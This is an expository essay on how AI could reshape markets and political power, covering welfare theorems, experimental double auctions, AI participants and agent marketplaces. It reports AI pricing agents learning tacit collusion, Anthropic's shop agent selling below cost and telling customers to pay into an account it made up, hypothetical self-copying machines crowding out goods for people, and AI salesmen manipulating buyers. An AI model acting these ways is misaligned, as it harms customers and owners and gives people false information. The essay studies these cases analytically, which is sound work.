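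In a democracy, a company that earned nearly all the income would have few owners, and they would have few votes. A majority could tax the company heavily or take it over and share the proceeds. Goldstein and Salib accept that this would slow economic growth, but they think it could be politically stable.

The theory explains how leaders behave when they need votes to stay in power, but not why they will go on needing votes. Many scholars think that ordinary people gained political power partly because governments needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that links public education and wider political rights to these needs. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* makes the related argument that democracies redistribute wealth partly out of geopolitical self-interest, because national power depends on a strong economy.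 So far, a strong economy has required many capable workers.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) concludes that elites who no longer depended on workers would have no incentive to support a basic income, and might undo reforms such as public education. He compares people facing AI to the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan, whose skill with swords was no match for conscripted peasants with rifles, and whose privileges soon disappeared. He also suggests that the leading AI companies could gain the power to strike by cutting off a country's access to systems it could not do without. A majority might then find it harder to take over such a company than selectorate theory implies. Carvalho presents these outcomes as tail risks, which are unlikely but deserve attention because they would be so bad.

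Goldstein and Salib's own account of democracy has a similar problem. They draw on a model in which the rich share their wealth because the poor might revolt. A promise to share isn't enough, since the rich could break it once the danger had passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise believable, because voting rights are hard to take back. But if revolt became impossible, the rich would have less reason to make the promise or to keep the system that enforces it.

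AI could make revolt much harder. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders and who have relatives among the people they are supposed to control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would remove this restraint, and that AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew.

Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to doubt this. New technology might give ordinary people access to powerful weapons, so governments could have more reason to fear their citizens. And the AI systems that replaced soldiers might have their own goals, which would bring them into conflict with the rulers. But a society in which governments share wealth because anyone might build a terrible weapon would be dangerous in other ways, and AI systems that bargained with the rulers might seek benefits for themselves rather than for people.

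The treatment of retired people is a better reason for hope. They don't work, and few of them could fight, yet many democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensions. This suggests that votes, habit and a sense of obligation can protect people whose labor nobody needs. But retired people have working children, and most workers expect to retire and want the system to last. Nobody knows whether the same protection would survive if almost no one worked.

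Citizens of existing democracies also start with the vote, and taking it away would require broad agreement or a coup. While people still have economic influence, a government could give everyone a stake in AI, perhaps as shares that later governments could not easily take away. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that shares the concern about incentives, predicts that labor-replacing AI will make existing powers more entrenched. If so, it matters a great deal how widely power and ownership are shared when the change begins.

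### Organized resistance

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but Jedlička argues that it leaves out the negative feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them and act on it. Some form unions, parties or protest movements, and others organize to oppose those groups.

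Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be stronger than earlier movements, because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organizing.

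The history gives good reason to expect resistance but less reason to expect it to succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing Riots were often short-lived. He also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to form a well-funded bloc to defend it. A strike like the screenwriters' puts pressure on employers only because they need the strikers' work, so AI might remove this kind of influence.

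The paper's second criticism is harder to answer. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an outcome that is "global and permanent", but countries differ in their laws, unions and welfare systems. Jedlička thinks the European Union may cope better with job losses than the United States, and that China's government may keep tighter control over how firms use AI. People could therefore lose influence in one country but keep it in another, and the second country might serve as an example.

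Kulveit and colleagues would expect a country to lose ground to its rivals if it kept people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply. But judging by the table, a country could automate the work and still leave ownership with its people. It would then lose ground only to the extent that paying people an income left less money for investment or defense. That loss might be large during an arms race, but it would be smaller than the loss from refusing to use AI.

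Timing may be a bigger problem. Resistance is most effective while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist. If wages rise before they collapse, as in the model that Kulveit and colleagues present, many workers would have the most bargaining power when they had little to complain about.

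## Whose wants a market serves

Hopeful writers judge a market by whether both sides accept its bargains, and the dependence view is that people also need something to bargain with. Economists have a more precise standard, Pareto efficiency, and two theorems about when markets meet it. Goldstein and Salib use these theorems to defend markets in a world with superhuman AI. The theorems are sound, but they guarantee less than the phrase "serves people" implies.

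### The two welfare theorems

Suppose an economy has *n* people. Person *i* starts out owning some goods and the ability to work, together written *ω*ᵢ, and consumes a bundle *x*ᵢ, a list of amounts of every good. If *p* is the list of prices, the bundle costs *p* · *x*ᵢ. The economy is in *competitive equilibrium* when everyone has chosen the best bundle they can afford, every firm makes as much profit as it can at those prices, and supply equals demand for every good.

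The **first welfare theorem** says that an equilibrium allocation *x*\* is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. It has several conditions:

- No buyer or seller is large enough to move prices.
- Everything people care about has a price, so there are no externalities.
- Buyers know what they are buying.
- People could always be at least slightly better off with some small change to their bundle.

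The proof is short. Imagine another allocation *x*′ that one person prefers and nobody likes less. The person who prefers it could not have afforded their new bundle, or they would have bought it already, so it costs more than the old one. Everyone else's new bundle costs at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought it and used the change to do even better. Adding up all the bundles gives

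*p* · *x*′₁ + … + *p* · *x*′ₙ > *p* · *x*\*₁ + … + *p* · *x*\*ₙ.

So *x*′ is worth more in total than *x*\*. But the firms were already producing the most valuable output they could at those prices, so *x*′ is impossible.

According to the **second welfare theorem**, for any Pareto efficient allocation *x*\*, there are prices *p* and transfers *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ, which add up to zero, that make *x*\* an equilibrium when each person has *p* · *ω*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ to spend, plus any profits from firms they own. A society that dislikes how a market shares things out could therefore move money between people and leave the rest to trade. The theorem also requires that people like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes, and that production not become cheaper per unit as it grows. The flight to Novosibirsk breaks this last condition because it has fixed costs.

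### One dose of medicine

A pharmacist has one dose of a medicine. A rich man with a mild cold would pay up to $100 to recover a day sooner. A woman who is seriously ill would give everything she has for it, but she has only $20. At any price between $20 and $100, the man buys the dose. Say he pays $60.

This outcome is Pareto efficient. The woman can be better off only if the man gives up the dose, and $20 is not enough to persuade him. If a charity had bought the dose and given it to her, she would have refused to sell it for $100, so no trade could have improved on that outcome either. Both outcomes are efficient, so Pareto efficiency can't be used to rank them.

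Ranking the outcomes by the total people would pay puts the man first, by $100 to $20. The woman's want is much stronger, but she can pay only $20. A market weights people's wants by their purchasing power in the same way. Goldstein and Salib accept that wealth and welfare can diverge, because an extra dollar usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one. They conclude that moving money from rich to poor could raise total welfare.

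In this case the second theorem offers an exact remedy. If the government moves $90 from the man to the woman, she has $110 and can outbid him. But the government would have to know who is seriously ill. If it gives $90 to anyone who claims to be, the man has a reason to say he is ill too. The facts about who needs what are as dispersed as the facts about tin, so whoever decides on the transfers has some of the same difficulties as Hayek's central planner. Real governments mostly base taxes and support on income, which is easier to observe, but doing so can affect how much people work.

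The example also makes markets look worse than they usually are, because it fixes the supply at one dose. If the medicine costs $5 to make and several firms sell it, competition pushes the price toward $5 and both customers can buy it. Purchasing power has little effect on who gets pencils, but much more on who gets land or anything else that firms can't easily make more of.

It also affects which products firms develop. Suppose a firm can afford to develop only one of two medicines. The first would treat 10,000 people who could each pay $1,000, and the second would treat a million people who could each pay $5. The first would bring in $10 million and the second $5 million, so the firm has good reason to choose the first, even though it would help only one percent as many people.

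### Losses that nobody has to pay for

The woman at the pharmacy at least made a bid, but the price may not reflect the wants of people harmed by an externality at all. Suppose the ten firms on the river save 50 by dumping, and the dumping does 80 worth of damage to the town downstream. The proof of the first theorem fails here because the townspeople can't buy clean water at a listed price, so an outcome they would much prefer need not cost more than the one they have.

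Goldstein and Salib follow the economist Ronald Coase in treating externalities as failures to bargain. The town could offer the firms 60 to stop, which would leave the firms better off by 10 and the town by 20. If the town had a legal right to clean water, the firms would need its permission to dump, and the 50 they gain from dumping would not be enough to buy it. Either way the river ends up clean, though the town is 60 poorer if it has to pay.

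This reasoning assumes that the town can afford to pay. If the townspeople value a clean river at 80 but can raise only 30, they can't pay the firms enough to stop polluting, and the river stays clean only if the town holds the right to it. The outcome then depends on both the law and the town's wealth. Cheaper bargaining, which Goldstein and Salib expect from AI, wouldn't change this.

People who don't exist yet can't bargain. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that prices reflect the wishes of people trading now, who mostly care little about the distant future. They suggest that people who expected to live for thousands of years would care more. But they admit that selfish people would still prefer investments whose benefits they could keep, so the unborn would gain mainly from things like new technology, which everyone can use.

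Goldstein and Salib also argue that most harmful externalities are local, such as the risk of a car crash, while a scientific discovery can benefit everyone. A larger population would therefore make good externalities more important, but not most harmful ones. This is a fair point about cars, but greenhouse gases affect the whole planet, and so would the kind of AI disaster that some writers fear.

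Making a market more competitive doesn't always help either. A monopoly that pollutes a river usually charges more and sells less than competing firms would, so breaking it up could lower prices and increase the pollution. Economists have known since the 1950s that when one condition for efficiency fails, meeting the others more closely can make the result worse.

### Wants that producers create

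Both theorems take people's preferences as given. John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that rich economies create many of the wants they satisfy. If so, satisfying those wants is weak evidence that the economy is doing people any good.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. If he did nothing to cause the demons, we should applaud the effort to find him shirts and squash. But if he brought them on himself, and trying to satisfy them stirs them up further, he might do better with fewer demons than with more goods. Galbraith had in mind advertising and the pressure to own what the neighbors own.

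The medicine example depends on measuring one person's need against another's, which many economists doubt anyone can do. Galbraith conceded that even comparisons within one person's life are open to challenge, since it is hard to prove that hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbor's new car. But his argument offers a way around this problem. If an advertiser created the envy, there may be a reason to give it less weight without measuring how much it hurts.

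Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He saw Galbraith's argument as the latest version of an old socialist claim that society has solved the problem of production and only has to distribute the results. He agreed that, apart from needs such as food and shelter, people learn what to want from others, and that most wants would not exist if nobody produced the things that satisfy them. But he denied that this makes those wants unimportant. Nobody would want novels if nobody had ever written one, yet few people conclude that literature is worthless.

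Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each producer tries to persuade customers, but so do its rivals, and their efforts are uncoordinated. Even together, these efforts are only one influence on people's tastes, alongside friends, teachers and everything else around them.

Hayek is right that where a want comes from doesn't settle whether it matters. This defeats the general form of Galbraith's argument, but not a narrower one. Someone who learns to love novels is usually glad of it afterward, while someone who was taught to gamble by a casino may wish they had never learned. The welfare theorems compare outcomes using one fixed set of preferences, so they can't be used to judge whether either person is better off for having acquired a new preference.

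Hayek's other point weakens as producers become more persuasive. In 1961 an advertiser had to show the same poster to everyone. An AI system that talks to each customer privately, and learns from millions of conversations what persuades people, could be a much larger part of a person's surroundings than a poster was.

### Who counts when machines trade

The proof of the first welfare theorem assumes participants with preferences and budgets but doesn't require them to be human, so the theorem holds even if some or all of them are machines. Whether the efficient outcome serves people depends on who the participants are and what they own, both of which the theorem takes as given.

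In *Post-AGI Economies*, Elija Perrier (2026) specifies who counts when we ask whether anyone is worse off. Humans always count. An AI counts if we class it as an *agent*, because it makes its own economic decisions, or as a *welfare subject*, because it can suffer, for example. It doesn't count if it is only a *tool*, which does what its design determines, or a *delegate*, which chooses on someone else's behalf. Perrier takes no position on whether any present AI system should count.

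Whether an outcome is efficient can depend on whether an AI counts as someone whose wants matter. Suppose people buy 60 units of electricity to heat their homes, and an AI that works for itself buys 40 to run calculations it prefers. If the AI counts, moving electricity to the homes would leave it worse off, so the outcome may be efficient. If the AI doesn't count, giving people its 40 units would help them and harm nobody who counts, so the same outcome at the same prices is inefficient.

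Being on the list does little to protect a person who has no money. She gets only what is free, and the theorem guarantees only that she couldn't be made better off without making someone else who counts worse off. The ways people could lose their purchasing power therefore matter a great deal to the dependence view.

AI delegates raise a different problem, because they may misunderstand their owners. Perrier proves a limit on how much worse off this can leave an owner. Suppose an AI shopper's estimate of what a bundle is worth to its owner is never wrong by more than $5. It may rate the best bundle $5 too low and another bundle $5 too high, so its choice can be at most $10 worse than the best one. The limit is reassuring only if someone can establish how large the errors are.

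Such errors can also distort prices. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of the economic questions that AI traders raise, explains that prices will still reflect people's wants if each shopper is a small part of the market and the mistakes are independent and cancel out. If a million AI shoppers all favor the same marketplace, or a third party learns to manipulate them, the mistakes add up. Producers would then respond to demand that doesn't match what anyone wants.

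### Machines that make more machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes study a market in which people own everything. Machines use a fixed supply of electricity to produce consumer goods and copies of themselves. Each machine's software determines how much of its output goes into copies before it starts making consumer goods. People can't change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets and can leave it switched off.

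In the efficient version of this economy, every machine makes exactly one copy to replace itself and uses the rest of its electricity to make things for people. The danger comes from small copying errors. Suppose each machine produces 3 units of output, and an error leads some machines to put 1.1 units into copies instead of 1. If these machines get as much electricity as the others, their descendants multiply by 1.1 each round while the others only replace themselves. Starting at one machine in a thousand, they would grow to about one in ten after 50 rounds.

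Whether the market stops this depends on what buyers can see. In the table, one firm runs one machine for one round. A unit of consumer goods and a normal machine each cost 1.

| | Normal machine | Drifted machine that buyers can't identify | Drifted machine that buyers can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the machine | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Firm buys electricity | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Firm sells the copies | +1 | +1.1 | 0 |
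| Firm sells consumer goods | +2 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Profit | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

If buyers can't recognize the drifted machine, its extra copies sell for as much as the consumer goods it fails to make, and the firm has no reason to switch it off. If buyers can read its code, the price of drifted machines can fall to zero. The firm would then lose money by running one, so it would leave the machine off and the drifted line would die out. Readable code doesn't guarantee this outcome, because Ely and Szentes also find an equilibrium in which everyone can read the code but all machines sell for the same price, and the drifted machines still spread.

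When the software is completely opaque, the only stable equilibrium is one where machines make only machines. There are so many of them that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself. A machine that made any consumer goods would leave less than one copy of itself, and its line would die out. People consume nothing, even though they own all the firms and electricity. The first welfare theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, because buyers don't know what they are buying.

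Ely and Szentes let buyers measure how many copies a machine made, with a small random error, and find that the efficient equilibrium is still unstable however small the error is. Suppose a measurement can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and larger errors are steadily rarer. A normal machine then never measures above 1.1. A machine that makes 1.1 copies measures above 1.1 half the time, so it leaves only 0.55 unsuspected copies per round on average. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies measures above 1.1 only about once in 200 times. It leaves about 1.005 unsuspected copies, slightly more than a normal machine's one, so it spreads.

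The proof of this result works only if the largest errors are vanishingly rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would go over the limit 5 percent of the time and leave only about 0.96 unsuspected copies, so the proof would not show that it spreads. The model also gives no timescale for the decline, and nobody in it reacts as the shops empty. Real people would probably notice well before consumption reached zero, and they might retrain the machines or stop using them.

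Even so, the model complicates the reply that a collapse in wages need not harm people who own the machines, because ownership protects people only if they can tell whether their property still serves their interests. People in this model own everything, but they don't benefit from it because the machines have stopped making anything people want to buy.

### Redistribution with AI participants

The hope that a government could tax the owners of AI and leave the rest to markets relies on the second welfare theorem. In a second paper also called *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) examines when this approach would still work if at least one AI is too capable for institutions to check or respond to reliably. Perrier argues that the usual method of proof can guarantee the intended outcome only if seven conditions hold.

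1. Prices exist that could support the outcome, which usually requires the same liking for mixtures as the ordinary theorem.
2. The list of who counts is settled and stays the same wherever the plan has to work.
3. Any right that money can't replace goes directly to whoever should have it. A right to refuse medical treatment might be an example.
4. If an AI's preferences change with its situation, there is a stable rule for choosing which of them to use.
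5. Nobody can reshape people's preferences between the transfers and the trading in a way that upsets the plan.
6. If AI systems can copy or rewrite themselves in ways that affect the outcome, someone regulates this or puts a price on it.
7. The authorities can tell whether they got the outcome they wanted.

The pharmacy example illustrates the fifth condition. The government gives the sick woman $90 so that she can outbid the man with the cold. Before she gets there, an AI salesman convinces her that a useless tonic will cure her, and she spends the money on it. Every sale is voluntary and every market clears, but the man with the cold gets the medicine. Perrier calls this a manipulation externality and distinguishes it from pollution because manipulation changes the preferences economists use to judge whether someone is worse off.

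Copying would cause trouble even if nobody lied. If a government pays $90 to each of ten AI systems that count as market participants, and one of them makes 990 copies of itself, paying the copies too would raise the bill from $900 to $90,000. The government would have to decide whether the copies are new participants or all the same one, and economics has no standard answer.

These conditions are demanding, but failing one of them wouldn't make redistribution useless. Perrier shows only that the usual proof would no longer guarantee the exact outcome, and leaves open whether some other method could. Human economies don't fully meet the conditions either, since advertisers constantly try to change people's preferences. Pensions still help retired people, even though no government can calculate the ideal transfers.

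Unlike the other conditions, the one about who counts determines what "efficient" means. Perrier gives every participant, human or machine, a weight between 0 and 1, and calls an economy efficient if no one with a weight above 0 could gain without a loss to another such participant. The paper on the first theorem counts humans by definition. Here, the institutions that govern the economy set all the weights, and the mathematics allows them to give humans a weight of 0. Perrier doesn't suggest that they should, but if they did, an economy that left people with nothing could still count as efficient.

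## What happens when machines replace people as traders

The welfare theorems assume that everyone picks the best bundle they can afford. People often pick badly, and machines that trade for them will make mistakes too. How much these mistakes matter depends on whether a market works well mainly because of its participants' skill or because of its rules. If the rules are the main reason, machines could take over the trading with little loss. Economists have studied this question since the 1950s by running small experimental markets.

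### Markets in a classroom

The economist Vernon Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, described markets he had been running in classrooms since 1955. He randomly divided each group into buyers and sellers and gave everyone a card with a price on it. A buyer's card showed the most she could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and her profit was the difference between that price and what she paid. A seller's card showed the least he could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Anyone could call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a double auction because both buyers and sellers name prices. After five to ten minutes, Smith closed the market, then reopened it with the same cards.

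His first test had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and the cards on each side ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Supply equals demand at a price of $2.00 and a quantity of six units. In the first round, people made five trades at an average of $1.80, and in the fifth they made six at an average of $2.03.

The prices on the cards don't guarantee this result. As Smith pointed out, each buyer could have traded with the seller whose card showed the same price. There would then have been 11 trades, and nobody would have gained anything. The six buyers with the highest cards and the six sellers with the lowest can gain a total of $7.50 by trading with each other.

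The rules of the auction helped. In an earlier experiment by Edward Chamberlin, people had walked around and bargained in pairs. According to Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Chamberlin's prices were volatile and his traders missed much of the possible gain. Smith made every offer public and let people trade again in later rounds. In another of his tests, only sellers could name prices, as in a shop. Prices began in the sellers' favor, averaging $2.50 against a predicted $2.25, but the sellers undercut each other, and by the third round the average was $2.12.

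The double auction didn't always reach the predicted price. When every seller had the same minimum of $3.10, the predicted price was also $3.10, which would have left sellers with no profit. The average price was still $3.32 in the fourth round. Smith also wrote that he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium only if people learned from one round to the next.

### Traders that bid at random

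Three decades later, two economists found that a market could do very well with traders that learned nothing. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the work began with a course he decided to teach at Carnegie Mellon University on computer trading, which many people blamed for the stock market crash of 1987. His students traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and they wanted him to enter a program too.

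He and Dan Gode wrote one line of code. A seller running it asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the value of the unit. The program had no memory and did not try to maximize its profit. Twelve copies traded with each other and captured about 99 percent of the possible gains, roughly the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder assumed their software had a bug and spent months looking for it.

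*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared people with two kinds of random program. One kind could bid any price, even at a loss. The other had what Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, which stopped it from buying above its value or selling below its cost.

The measure was efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the largest gains possible. In Smith's first test the maximum was $7.50. If the buyer with the $1.75 card had bought a unit instead of the buyer with the $3.25 card, the total would have fallen to $6.00, an efficiency of 80 percent. Gode and Sunder tried five sets of values and costs, and *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies.

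| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no limit | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Random, with limit | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| People | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |

With the limit, the random programs did about as well as people in four of the markets and better in the fifth. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motivation or intelligence.

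### Why random bids can work

If nobody trades at a loss, a market loses efficiency mainly when a unit goes to the wrong buyer or comes from the wrong seller. When traders bid at random, the mistakes that waste more happen less often. Suppose a unit for sale is worth $100 to one buyer and $20 to another. Each bids a random amount up to their own value, and the higher bid wins. The $20 buyer wins only 10 percent of the time, and each such win wastes $80, so the average loss is $8. If the unit is worth $90 to the second buyer instead, that buyer wins 45 percent of the time, but each win wastes only $10, so the average loss is $4.50.

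The worst case lies in between. A second buyer with a value of $50 wins a quarter of the time and wastes $50, an average loss of $12.50. With many $50 buyers, one of them will nearly always bid close to $50, so the $100 buyer loses about half the time and the average loss is $25. This matches Sunder's floor of 75 percent for an auction with binding bids in which the highest bid wins. Letting sellers name prices as well raises the floor to 81 percent, provided that traders get repeated chances to make a deal. Giving the unit to a random buyer would have no such floor, because the chance of choosing the $100 buyer would shrink toward zero as the number of buyers grew.

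The result weakens when markets are connected. Sunder reports that efficiency falls if traders hold stocks of goods between one market and the next. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* reports that random programs in a series of connected markets did significantly worse than people in comparable experiments. Making pencils involves a long series of connected markets, so the experiments with a single good probably understate how much skill an economy needs.

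### What the random traders still contributed

The most serious criticism concerns the limit on losses. Gode and Sunder treated it as a form of market discipline, but Gjerstad and Shachat argue that no market could enforce it. Suppose a buyer brings $200 to an auction for something worth $50 to her. The organizers can stop her from bidding more than $200, because she couldn't pay, but they have no reason to stop her from bidding $150 and don't know that the item is worth less than that to her. To enforce Gode and Sunder's limit, they would have to ask her what the item is worth to her, search her for money beyond that amount and confiscate it.

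The limit therefore describes the traders, who know what a unit is worth to them and refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. Sunder comes close to granting this. He calls the limit almost indistinguishable from an ordinary budget, but he lists the judgment to avoid losses among his assumptions. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that three economists had already proved a similar result in 1975: in an economy without externalities, random proposals lead to a Pareto efficient outcome if nobody proposes a trade that would make them worse off.

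So a market needs very little skill from its participants, but they must know their own interests and be able to say no. The hopeful argument relies on the same two things, and an AI shopper could easily get them wrong. A program that estimates a $50 chair is worth $150 to its owner resembles the random traders without a limit, who captured less than half of the possible gains in one market.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices settle down when programs trade at random. The typical spread of prices within a round (the standard deviation) was 8.53 for random programs and 1.70 for people. Prices do tend to narrow during a round, because the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first. But prices are just as scattered at the start of each new round. They imagine a grain exchange where the day's first three contracts sell for $624, $371 and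 $736, and prices swing like this every day. A simple program that tracks which offers traders have accepted reduces the spread to 1.74, almost the same as for people.

If the price of tin jumps between $371 and $736 while nothing has changed, Hayek's toy maker can learn very little from it. A market of random traders can get goods to the right people and still fail to produce the information that Hayek thought prices should convey.

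Efficiency also doesn't measure how traders share the gains. In Smith's first test, the buyer with the $3.25 card and the seller with the $0.75 card would gain $2.50 between them at any price they both accepted, so efficiency would be the same. At $2.00 they would gain $1.25 each, while at $3.00 the seller would gain $2.25 and the buyer 25 cents. According to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021), Gode and Sunder themselves noted that individual profits strayed further from the expected pattern when random programs traded than when people did. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later wrote programs that adjusted their profit margins after watching other trades. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* explains that this brought individual profits much closer to their equilibrium levels, in some cases reducing the gap by a factor of about ten.

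In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what each unit was worth to each trader. Smith wrote the values on cards, and Gode and Sunder put them in their software. An efficiency of 99 percent means that goods went to the traders with the highest assigned values. Such a score cannot show whether a program has judged a real buyer's wants correctly.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

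Unlike a program that bids at random, a more capable one can learn to compete less aggressively with its rivals. Sellers gain from this if they have market power, which means enough influence to move prices. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* (Kimbrough and Smyth, 2018) reports experiments in which giving traders market power consistently pushed prices away from the competitive level. Prices still reached that level when people were told everyone's values and costs.

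In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market where competing firms had market power. Each program tried different prices and tracked which ones earned the most. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

The programs usually learned to charge more than competing firms would. Suppose two firms would earn 100 each if they competed hard and 200 each if they set prices together as a monopoly. On that scale, the programs earned about 170 to 190 each in most versions of the experiment. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually went back up. This made undercutting unprofitable. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and a real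 firm could hardly run that many with real customers.

Petrol stations provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They couldn't observe which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behavior, such as more frequent price changes. In their working paper, stations with local competitors raised their margins by about 9 percent on average after they appeared to adopt the software. In places with two stations, margins rose by about 28 percent if both adopted it, but didn't rise if only one did. The increase came about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the software weakened competition, since better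 demand prediction alone should have helped a station even if its rival had no software.

Language models do not need such practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. The agents soon reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in their instructions had a large effect on prices, which were lower when the instructions reminded an agent that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. Neither version of the instructions mentioned collusion, so an owner could raise prices this way without meaning to.

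In these cases, capable traders made the market worse for customers. The random programs showed that good rules can make up for traders who know too little, but the same rules may not protect buyers from sellers who have learned that a price war would hurt them both.

### Agents that shop, haggle and run a store

In the pricing experiments, an agent only had to choose a price. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) was a simulated market where AI agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages and paid for orders. In its main experiments, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that served certain dishes and had parking. Here too, the researchers specified what each customer wanted and what it was worth.

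The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool returned the right businesses, but did much worse when they had to sort through many options themselves. All of them tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did. If real shoppers used such agents, businesses would have good reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food. A rule could fix part of this, for example by holding all offers for a minute and showing them together. Gode and Sunder's auctions became more efficient in much the same way when they collected bids before choosing the best.

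In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), an agent based on the company's Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, using real goods and money. The agent chose suppliers, set prices and talked to customers, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It offered a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers, and for a time it told people to pay into an account it had made up.

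The customers got tungsten below cost, and Anthropic covered the loss. The shop gave the people who talked to it what they wanted at the expense of its owner, which had asked it to make a profit.

A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. It used newer models and mostly made money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent acting as chief executive helped less. It also approved a plan to lock in the price of a large onion delivery months ahead, before someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Rules again made up for some of the agents' lack of judgment, although people had to notice which rules the shop needed.

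Project Deal (2026), another Anthropic experiment, had agents trade on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude asked them what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then haggled with each other. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Anthropic also varied which model represented each person. Stronger models got better prices, but people with weaker models rated their deals about as fair as those with stronger ones did. A person who loses money in this way has no obvious reason to complain or switch to another agent. In a market where richer people could buy stronger agents, differences in purchasing power might grow without anyone noticing.

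### Agents that pay each other to solve problems

Some researchers use trade inside an AI system to organize its work. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, took the idea from Hayek. Their agents all run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions. Each has a condition for bidding, an action, a fixed bid and some money. At every step, the agents whose conditions are met bid in an auction for the right to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the "house" if no agent has acted yet. Any reward for solving the task goes to the agent whose action earns it.

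For example, suppose a planner bids 2, an executor then bids 5, and a verifier bids 8 and submits the answer. A correct answer earns 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives from the next agent | Change if the answer is right | Change if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 | +3 | +3 |
| Executor | 5 | 8 | +3 | +3 |
| Verifier | 8 | – | +2 | −8 |

After a wrong answer, only the verifier loses money. If this keeps happening, it goes bankrupt and stops paying the executor, which then starts losing money too. Over many tasks, the losses reach the agents that caused them. All agents also pay rent. The system replaces bankrupt agents with revised versions and makes slightly altered copies of rich ones. A new agent bids slightly more than its rivals so that it gets at least one chance to act.

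Qi and colleagues report that a group of limited agents built on a small model improved from 15.9 to 57.0 percent on a set of mathematics problems, while a single agent that could attempt the whole problem scored 51.9. However, 57.0 was the group's best run, and its average was 43.9, well below the single agent. The results on other tasks were more convincing. The group beat a single agent using the same model at designing efficient computations for a chip, and it repeatedly found a layout that engineers already knew to be good. No one had described this layout to the agents, which earned money only by breaking the efficiency record. On questions about company finances, the group averaged 52.5 percent, against 45.0 for the single agent.

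The finance test also shows that the gains came mostly from selection among agents and less from bidding. Removing auctions lowered the average only from 52.5 to 48.0, while removing copies of successful agents lowered it to 33.5 and removing revised versions of failed ones lowered it to 26.0. This fits the design, since an agent's bid never changes after the agent enters the market. Bids therefore can't respond to changing circumstances, which is what made prices useful in Hayek's account.

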